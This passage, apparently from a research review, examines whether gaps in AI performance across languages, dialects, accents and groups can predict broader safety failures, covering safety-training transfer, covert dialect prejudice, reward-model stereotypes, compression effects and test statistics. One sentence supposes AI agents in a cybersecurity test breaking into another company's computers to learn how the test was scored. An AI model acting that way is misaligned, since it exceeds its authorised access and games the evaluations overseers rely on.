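Across four large models, most non-English languages had weaker protection than English, a larger loss of usefulness, or both, and many had both. Chinese had nearly the same protection as English but lost more usefulness in most of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost less usefulness in some languages than in English, but only because its safety training had less effect there. Llama-3.3's loss of usefulness in other languages was the closest to its loss in English.

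Refusals explain only part of the loss. On two of the three sets of requests, safety training made little difference to how often the models refused, but the answers became less useful, mainly because they were less practical or covered less. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed this. The judge seems fairly reliable, since native speakers of English, Chinese and Korean agreed with its choice of winner 88% to 93% of the time when neither they nor the judge called a tie. But each language had only 300 requests, so chance could move a model's figure by nearly 6 points, and small differences between languages mean little.

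In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of the smaller Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary examples in all six languages. The table shows how often the copy without safety training won, with the released Qwen3-32B for comparison. It leaves out Korean, in which the small models produced garbled text.

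| Language | Qwen3-8B, English-only safety data | Qwen3-32B, as released |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

The safety data reduced usefulness most in English, the language it was written in. The true contrast with English may be even larger, because the copy without safety data had seen more examples in the other languages, which should have helped it beat the safety-trained copy there. Chinese is close to English in the released model but not in the researchers' own model. They attribute this to Alibaba having done more safety training in Chinese. Both results suggest that the effects of safety training depend heavily on which languages its examples cover.

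This experiment explains Qwen3's results better than those of the other models. If a language's only problem were too few safety examples, it should have less protection but also lose less usefulness. Many of the languages had less protection and lost more usefulness. This may be because the models understand these languages less well, which makes it harder for them to tell a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training changed scores on ordinary tasks by about the same amount in every language, but this doesn't rule out weaker comprehension. If comprehension is the cause, a gap in skill would lead directly to a gap in safety, as premise 4 requires.

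### Prejudice beneath polite answers

Studies of dialect prejudice give a reason to doubt that connection. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the older of two main studies, gave 12 language models tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE), without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models expected to describe the writer. The models associated AAE with words such as "lazy" and "dirty", and their associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. In a hypothetical murder trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant spoke AAE and 22.8% when the defendant spoke SAE.

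Those models are now old, but the study's finding about training on human feedback is still relevant. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated each model's strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect hinted at race, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.6$). The feedback training apparently changed how the model talked about Black people but not how it judged someone who wrote in AAE.

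This test compared two releases from one company, which may have differed in ways other than human feedback, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that feedback had no effect. Hofmann and colleagues also overstate their result when they write in their discussion that human feedback is associated with stronger covert prejudice, since their test found no significant increase.

They suggest that the pattern arises because people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of training data and raters penalise it. Few people look for prejudice against a dialect, so on this explanation the feedback did not cover it.

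Hofmann and colleagues also found that larger models predicted AAE text better but were *more* prejudiced against its speakers. The University of Washington accent study found a similar split between accurate transcripts and lower ratings. A comprehension gap can therefore shrink while prejudice grows, and a developer who judged prejudice by the comprehension gap would then draw the wrong conclusion.

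Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The paper won a best paper award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Its authors are at Dalhousie University, and the "Dalhousie study" described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) is the same work. They gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked for a judgement of the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they computed

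$$q = \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{SAE}),$$

where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word, adjusted for its length. For negative adjectives, the average $q$ was 0.154 for AAE, 0.123 for Pidgin and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English. So the models were roughly 17% more likely to choose a negative word for AAE than for SAE, and 15% less likely for Nigerian Standard English.

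These effects are modest. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, and dialect shifted the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as these facts did. The AAE result is more convincing than the Pidgin one, because AAE made negative words more likely and positive words less likely. Pidgin made both kinds more likely and raised "loud" and "quiet" almost equally, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes Pidgin as the most severely penalised.

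Abdullah and Orji also found that models were more negative about varieties they found harder to predict. Average perplexity was 243 for AAE, 195 for Pidgin, 71 for SAE and 46 for Nigerian Standard English, and its correlation with negative $q$ was 0.92. If unfamiliar wording leads to harsher judgements, a skill gap could be an early sign of prejudice. But the correlation is based on only four varieties and could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.08$), and one of the four, SAE, has a $q$ of zero by definition. The correlation is also across varieties, whereas Hofmann and colleagues compared models and found the opposite pattern for AAE.

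The study does not show what safety training does to such prejudice, because the researchers left the comparison of models before and after instruction training for later work. They did not test decisions either. Abdullah says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities and that ordinary testing of a model's output will not catch it. The bias could therefore be an early signal, but according to the paper, biases in probabilities have predicted biased behaviour only weakly in earlier research.

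### Reward models that avoid some stereotypes

A bias in a reward model can spread to the models that developers train with it. Yang's dialect tests found small effects in no consistent direction. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined stereotypes about race, religion, gender and occupation. They gave reward models pairs of sentences, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it, and recorded which scored higher.

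One highly ranked model, Skywork-8B, preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of pairs about religion (only 78 pairs), but in just 36% of pairs about gender and 42% about occupation. These opposite tendencies cancelled out, so the figure for all pairs was 49%, which is almost neutral. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

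For 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared these results with scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better at recognising safe and moral answers (rank correlation 0.80). They were also more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, $p = 0.07$). The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared only models built on the same family of base models. A high overall score therefore isn't a dependable sign that a model has learned to avoid stereotypes in general.

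Two measures of the same bias can disagree. The model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, but it preferred the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of the sentence pairs. An auditor who used only the pronoun test would have passed the model despite its preference for stereotypes.

InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes best of the five models the researchers studied closely, preferring the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 59% of pairs. However, it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a sensible but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, these figures fell to 45% and 13%. The model's apparent fairness depended on how the prompt was worded, which makes this among the clearest cases of brittle trained preferences in these studies.

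### Learned case by case, or thinly covered

These results have two possible explanations. A model may learn safety as a collection of separate responses to particular words, groups and languages, and would then be likely to fail on anything unfamiliar. Or it may learn a more general rule but have too few examples to apply it reliably everywhere. More data should then fix the weak spots and help elsewhere too.

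A simple model treats the difference as one of degree. Let $n_g$ be the number of safety examples about group $g$, and let $\lambda$ be the share of their effect that carries over to other groups. The effective amount of training for group $g$ is then

$$e_g = n_g + \lambda \sum_{k \ne g} n_k.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the model learns entirely case by case, and if it is 1, everything it learns carries over to other cases. Suppose developers have 1,000 examples about group A, 50 about group B and none about group C, which stands for any situation they did not think of. They notice that B is less well protected and collect another 950 examples about it.

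| Group | $\lambda = 0.1$, before | $\lambda = 0.1$, after | $\lambda = 0.5$, before | $\lambda = 0.5$, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,005 | 1,100 | 1,025 | 1,500 |
| B | 150 | 1,100 | 550 | 1,500 |
| C | 105 | 200 | 525 | 1,000 |

The gap between A and B closes in both cases. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, C still has less than a fifth as much effective training as the others, and the developers' test no longer shows any sign of a problem. Before the fix, the gap was informative because B was much further behind A when less carried over. But interpreting the gap this way requires knowing how many examples each group had. Outsiders rarely know this, and without the counts a large gap could mean either little carry-over or very little data.

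The evidence suggests that safety training carries over only partly from one case to another. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, found that refusal rates within a model differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted, but that the effects of further training a small model carried over to groups not included in that training. Purely case-by-case learning would not produce that carry-over, and full carry-over is equally hard to reconcile with the English-only experiment or with reward models that avoid racial stereotypes while preferring gender stereotypes.

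Premise 4 therefore has some support for safety training. Trained behaviour varies by language, group and wording, and uneven training data is a plausible cause of much of that variation, as it is for accent gaps. But the useful evidence comes from direct measurements of gaps in refusals and preferences. None of these studies shows that a model with a large gap in transcription or comprehension also has poor safety training, and Hofmann and colleagues' larger models are a counterexample for dialect prejudice.

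There is not even indirect evidence that the inference extends to goals. Suppose AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. It is hard to see how performance gaps between accents, dialects or user groups could have predicted this, because the agents would have had the skills they needed but used them for something their developers did not want.

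## Using subgroup gaps as a safety test

Premise 5 is that a subgroup gap can be detected early enough, and with little enough effort, to act on. "Early" could mean during training, before release, or before the system fails in some more serious way. There is fairly good evidence that gaps appear early in training, at least in image classifiers, but much less reason to think that developers could use them to predict a serious failure, which is the purpose of a safety test.

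### In the first epochs of training

A classifier is usually trained on the same data many times, and each pass through the data is an *epoch*. A model that can use a shortcut tends to learn it first, so in early epochs it gets the ordinary examples right and the exceptions wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, JTT, based on this pattern. JTT trains one model for a limited number of epochs, lists the training examples it still gets wrong, and then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. On the waterbird task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 73% to 87% without using background labels for the training pictures.

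The list catches most of the worst-served group, but it consists mainly of other examples:

| Task | Share of the worst group that is on the list | Share of the list that comes from the worst group | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| Hair colour | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| Contradiction | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Toxic comments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

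Someone reading the list for the bird task would find a waterbird on land in about one picture in five, which might be enough to notice the pattern. On the contradiction task, the equivalent figure would be one example in 45. The method also doesn't give a very early signal, since on the bird task it worked best when the first model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs. It needs some group labels to choose the settings. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird task was only 62.5%. A small labelled set is enough (119 pictures did as well as the full set), but somebody has to suspect that the background matters before they can label it.

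Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, separated the groups after only one or two epochs on four image tasks. Their method, Spare, ignores whether the model is right and looks for clusters in its outputs within each class. They also prove, for a small two-layer network, why such clusters should form. Early in training the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions of the bird and the background to its output grow roughly in proportion to

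$$\underbrace{\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}}_{\text{bird}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}}_{\text{background}}.$$

Here $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two features, $n$ is the number of pictures, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of pictures with background $s$ in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$.

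In an invented set of 1,000 pictures, half waterbirds and half landbirds, 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds are on water and the rest are on land. The fraction is 0.5 for the bird and 0.45 for the background. If the squared strength is 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, multiplying gives contributions of 0.5 and 0.9. With waterbirds counted as positive, a waterbird on water scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and a waterbird on land scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The two scores are already far apart, and the network misclassifies the waterbirds on land.

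In three of the four tasks, however, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so "epoch 1" was not the start of its training. For a network trained from scratch on a subset of ImageNet, the researchers show clusters from epoch 8. These clusters revealed that the network associated green leaves with insects, a shortcut nobody had deliberately introduced, and that it mistook many frogs for insects. It still relied on the leaves at the end of training, so the early sign was accurate.

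This is good evidence that developers can detect some shortcuts early, but it comes from image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same pictures. A large language model trains on much of its text only about once, so there may be no equivalent of the first few epochs. An early gap can also have causes other than a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that gaps can arise even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

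Waiting also has a downside, because once a classifier has memorised the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers did, a developer can no longer find them in the training data and needs new test data from the right groups.

### When developers shrink a model

Developers often compress a model before release so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. *Pruning* removes some of its parameters, *quantisation* stores them less precisely, and *distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate it. If a model uses some parameters mainly for a rare group, compression might worsen its performance on that group while barely changing the average.

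*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the celebrity hair colour task. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the model wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5% in relative terms, compared with 6.3% for everyone else.

That contrast depends heavily on the choice of measure. The rate for men rose from 0.9% to about 1.4% but stayed well below the rate for women. The share of blond people whom the model missed rose by 40% among women and by 8% among men, while total errors rose by about 25% for both. The differences by age are more convincing, because total errors rose by 49% for older men and by 8% for younger men. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also found that networks can lose up to about 90% of their parameters without added bias if developers prune and retrain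 them carefully.

The clearest speech example comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who removed layers from Whisper's audio encoder and connected it to a language model. Removing two layers from the largest version lowered the average word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but it also raised the average error rate to 37.6%, so the problem would have been clear without a subgroup test.

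So only the first step fits the idea of an early warning, and the change there is less than one point. The researchers retrained the connecting part of the system only once for each depth, so some of the change could be luck. Their significance test resampled recordings, which could not account for variation between training runs. In the smaller versions of Whisper, the average got worse at the first step. On another collection, accent gaps did not clearly widen.

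*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Pruning half the weights of Whisper large-v3 (setting them to zero) raised its word error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers. The gap more than doubled, and differences in background noise did not explain it. But pruning the smallest Whisper model reduced the ratio between the worst and best groups, and distillation narrowed gaps in 21 of 27 settings.

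Compression can also make a model produce repetitive or grossly overlong text. After 4-bit quantisation, the smallest model did this on 9.2% of Hausa-accented recordings, up from 1.5%. The largest model had no significant increase for any accent.

Results for text are similarly uneven:

- In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), 4-bit quantisation cost Llama-3.1-8B 0.3 points of translation quality from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.
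- *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), which compares 11 methods, reports that averages frequently conceal the damage. Models often stayed fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong.
- Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found slightly more stereotyping and unfairness but less toxicity.

Some of this damage comes from how engineers compress the model. Many quantisation methods use sample text to decide which parameters to preserve most accurately. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports modest improvements across languages when that text is multilingual. A gap that opens during compression may therefore reflect the sample text more than the original model.

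Two of these results do involve prediction. In the translation study, languages with worse scores before quantisation generally lost more. Ginjala and colleagues found that ranking Whisper models by their gaps gave the same order before and after quantisation in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the gap sizes changed. Both results are useful to a developer choosing a model before compressing it. But in both cases, a group's poor results predict later poor results for the same group, which is close to the weak reading.

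Compression may be more useful for finding fragile inputs. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of pruning and picked out the pictures that most pruned models labelled differently from most unpruned ones. Even the unpruned models got only about half of these pictures right, little better than chance. Rare attributes were over-represented among them, and finding the pictures required no group labels.

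### What developers test before release

Developers publish *system cards* or *model cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes an unusually direct accent test. OpenAI turned written test questions into speech using 27 English voices, based on speakers from many countries, and compared the results with those for its three standard voices. GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense. OpenAI also found that how often the model refused requests it should refuse did not vary across voices.

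OpenAI presented this mainly as a question of fairness, describing the risk as a difference in "quality of service". Elsewhere in the card, it also cited the accent test when discussing whether synthetic voices are a realistic substitute for real users' audio, which is a limited use of accents as evidence of robustness. OpenAI said its tests might not cover intonation, background noise or people talking over each other, and it did not suggest that the accent result settled those questions.

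OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a later generation of voice models, groups its safety results by type of content, such as sexual material or emotional reliance, and describes no comparison by accent. OpenAI treats good results on difficult synthetic requests as a sign that "safety training is transferring" to clear cases, but warns that this may not hold for real conversations. This inference about generalisation does not use differences between speakers.

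Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switching between languages as known problems for the translation model's language detection, but gives no figures by accent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety "across multiple languages" as a single change from the previous model, which could hide a gap between languages.

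None of these cards uses the size of a subgroup gap to forecast other failures. OpenAI's test of refusals in different voices is the most relevant to safety because it measures a safety behaviour directly rather than inferring it from transcription errors.

### Finding groups that nobody named

A test with a fixed list of accents can miss a group defined by a combination of attributes. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, automated the search. They attach labels to each recording, such as the speaker's gender, the speaking rate and the number of pauses. They then consider every combination of labels that covers at least 3% of the recordings. For a subgroup $I$ and a model $M$, the *divergence* is

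$$\Delta_f(I, M) = f(I, M) - f(\text{all recordings}, M),$$

where $f$ is a measure such as the word error rate. The size limit keeps the search manageable, because once a combination falls below 3%, every narrower version of it does too. The search took about a second or less on each of four datasets, although one had 47,736 eligible subgroups.

The recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had an overall word error rate of 6.1% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The search found a rate of 17.3% for women speaking quickly in short clips with few pauses, and 9.9% for men speaking the same way. The rate for these men was also above average, so part of the problem is fast speech in short clips, which could affect anyone. An audit by gender alone would have missed this. Labels for speaking style can therefore bring a developer closer to a cause than demographic labels.

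The same search can check a model update. *Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing wav2vec 2.0 with a larger version raised overall accuracy on spoken commands from 91.7% to 93.2%, but lowered it in 32% of subgroups. Accuracy fell most, from 97% to 76%, for men who spoke slowly and asked the system to activate something. Switching to a different model, HuBERT, improved accuracy in 97% of subgroups.

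Such a wide search will also find differences due to chance. Koudounas and colleagues count a subgroup as significantly different if a standard test statistic, $t$, exceeds 2. Even if a recogniser performed equally well for everyone, about 110 of the 2,414 LibriSpeech subgroups would pass that test. A strict correction for this many comparisons would require a $t$ of about 4.3, and the group of fast-speaking women falls short at 4.16. That correction is too harsh here because the subgroups overlap, so the finding is probably real, but a developer should still confirm it on new recordings.

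Like the measures of worst-case subpopulation risk, the search can't find a group that depends on something nobody recorded.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one group and 87% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.113)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

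examples per group. A difference between 90% and 80% would need only about 200. "No significant difference" is therefore reassuring only if the test was large enough to find one.

A smaller test is enough if both groups answer the same questions. Suppose the model gets 4% of the questions right only in the first accent and 1% right only in the second, which produces the same 3-point gap. About 430 questions read in both accents are then enough, because questions with the same result in both no longer add noise. Synthetic voices and paired dialect questions have this advantage.

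A test is weaker than its sample size suggests when many recordings come from the same person. The spoken-command test had 3,793 recordings but only ten speakers, so a subgroup such as "men aged 22 to 40 who speak quickly" might depend on a few voices. With $m$ recordings per speaker and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors on the same speaker's recordings, the tester has to multiply the required sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 100 recordings per speaker and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 1,770 examples per group become about 10,500, from 105 speakers.

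Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons produce one false alarm on average when there are no real differences. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of examples needed per group from 1,770 to about 3,370.

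### How much a gap should change a developer's mind

A real, well-measured gap still has to reveal something about the failure that worries the developer. Suppose that 30% of comparable models are brittle, that 60% of the brittle ones have a large gap, and that 30% of the others have one too. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) The chance that a model with a large gap is brittle is

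$$P(\text{brittle} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.39} \approx 46\%.$$

If there is no large gap, the chance falls to 20%. A rise from 30% to 46% would justify more tests, but hardly cancelling a release.

This assumes that the developer knows whether the gap is real. With ordinary testing the signal gets weaker, and with careless testing it almost disappears:

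| How the developer looks for a gap | Alarm if the model is brittle | Alarm if it is not | Chance of brittleness after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| One comparison, 80% power, 5% level | 50% | 27.5% | 44% |
| 20 comparisons at the 5% level, any result counts | 81% | 73% | 32% |

The last row assumes that at most one of the 20 groups has a real gap. A developer who tests 20 accents and treats any significant result as a warning would learn almost nothing, because most sound models would also produce at least one significant result.

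A direct test will often be better. If adding street noise to recordings caught 90% of the brittle models with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a bad result would raise the estimated probability that a model is brittle from 30% to 79%. The subgroup gap is attractive mainly because developers ought to measure it anyway, for the sake of the people affected, so using it as a warning takes almost no extra work.

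Nobody knows the hit rate or false-alarm rate of subgroup gaps as a test for broken refusals or unintended goals. To find out whether gaps come before serious failures, researchers would need to record the gaps of many models at release and then count each model's later failures. Stress tests correlate only weakly with one another, so there is little reason to expect a strong link.

### When closing the gap becomes the goal

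Once a gap counts as a safety test, developers have a reason to close it. The easiest way is to collect data from the groups in the test. This helps those groups, but it may leave the model's other weaknesses unchanged.

Suppose that, in the previous example, developers close four-fifths of all large gaps without making any model less brittle. Then 12% of brittle models and 6% of the others have a large gap. Finding one still raises the estimated chance that a model is brittle to 46%, but few models have one. For a model without a large gap, the estimate is now 29%, up from 20%. Passing the test is almost no evidence that a model isn't brittle, because 88% of brittle models pass.

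Yang and colleagues provide a real example from image classification. They tested JTT on telling city cars from country cars, where a model can use two shortcuts, the background and an object near the car, such as a cow or a fire hydrant. When JTT made its list of errors after one epoch, the final model lost 8 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds and 13 on unusual objects. When it made the list after two epochs, the final model lost 23 points on backgrounds and 5 on objects. A developer who tracked only the objects would have chosen the second model and reported that the gap had shrunk by more than half. In the task with frogs and insects, JTT raised accuracy on the rarer kind of frog picture from 81% to 92% but lowered it on the rarer kind of insect picture from 92% to 75%. Spare avoided most of this trade-off, so it isn't inevitable.

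The GPT-4o accent test has a related weakness. OpenAI trained the model on a varied set of voices so that it would behave the same way for everyone, but does not state in the system card whether the 27 test voices were separate from those. The good result is welcome for speakers whose voices resemble the training voices, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of voice.

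The obvious remedy is to keep some groups out of training and test on them. A developer with recordings of 20 accents might train on 15 and hold out the other five. If extra data narrows the gap for the 15 but not for the five, the model has learned those accents without getting better at accents in general. If the gap narrows for all 20, the improvement extends beyond the accents used in training. Li and colleagues' experiment with Whisper shows how useful this can be, because the harm from extra training showed up only on the separate documentary recordings.

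Sealing off groups is difficult when a model is trained on audio from the internet, because the training data probably includes most accents already. Developers may have to record new material or search the training data for similar speech. The sealed groups also stop being a fair test once developers have repeatedly used them to choose between models, and then they need replacing. It is also hard to justify giving five groups a worse product for the sake of a measurement. Developers can avoid that by running the experiment on a smaller trial model or by adding the sealed data before release, but either way they have tested the training method and not the exact model that people will use.

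Testing on sealed accents also measures only how well a model handles new accents. A developer who wants to test how it handles noise, new topics or unfamiliar kinds of harmful request has to keep some of those out of training too.
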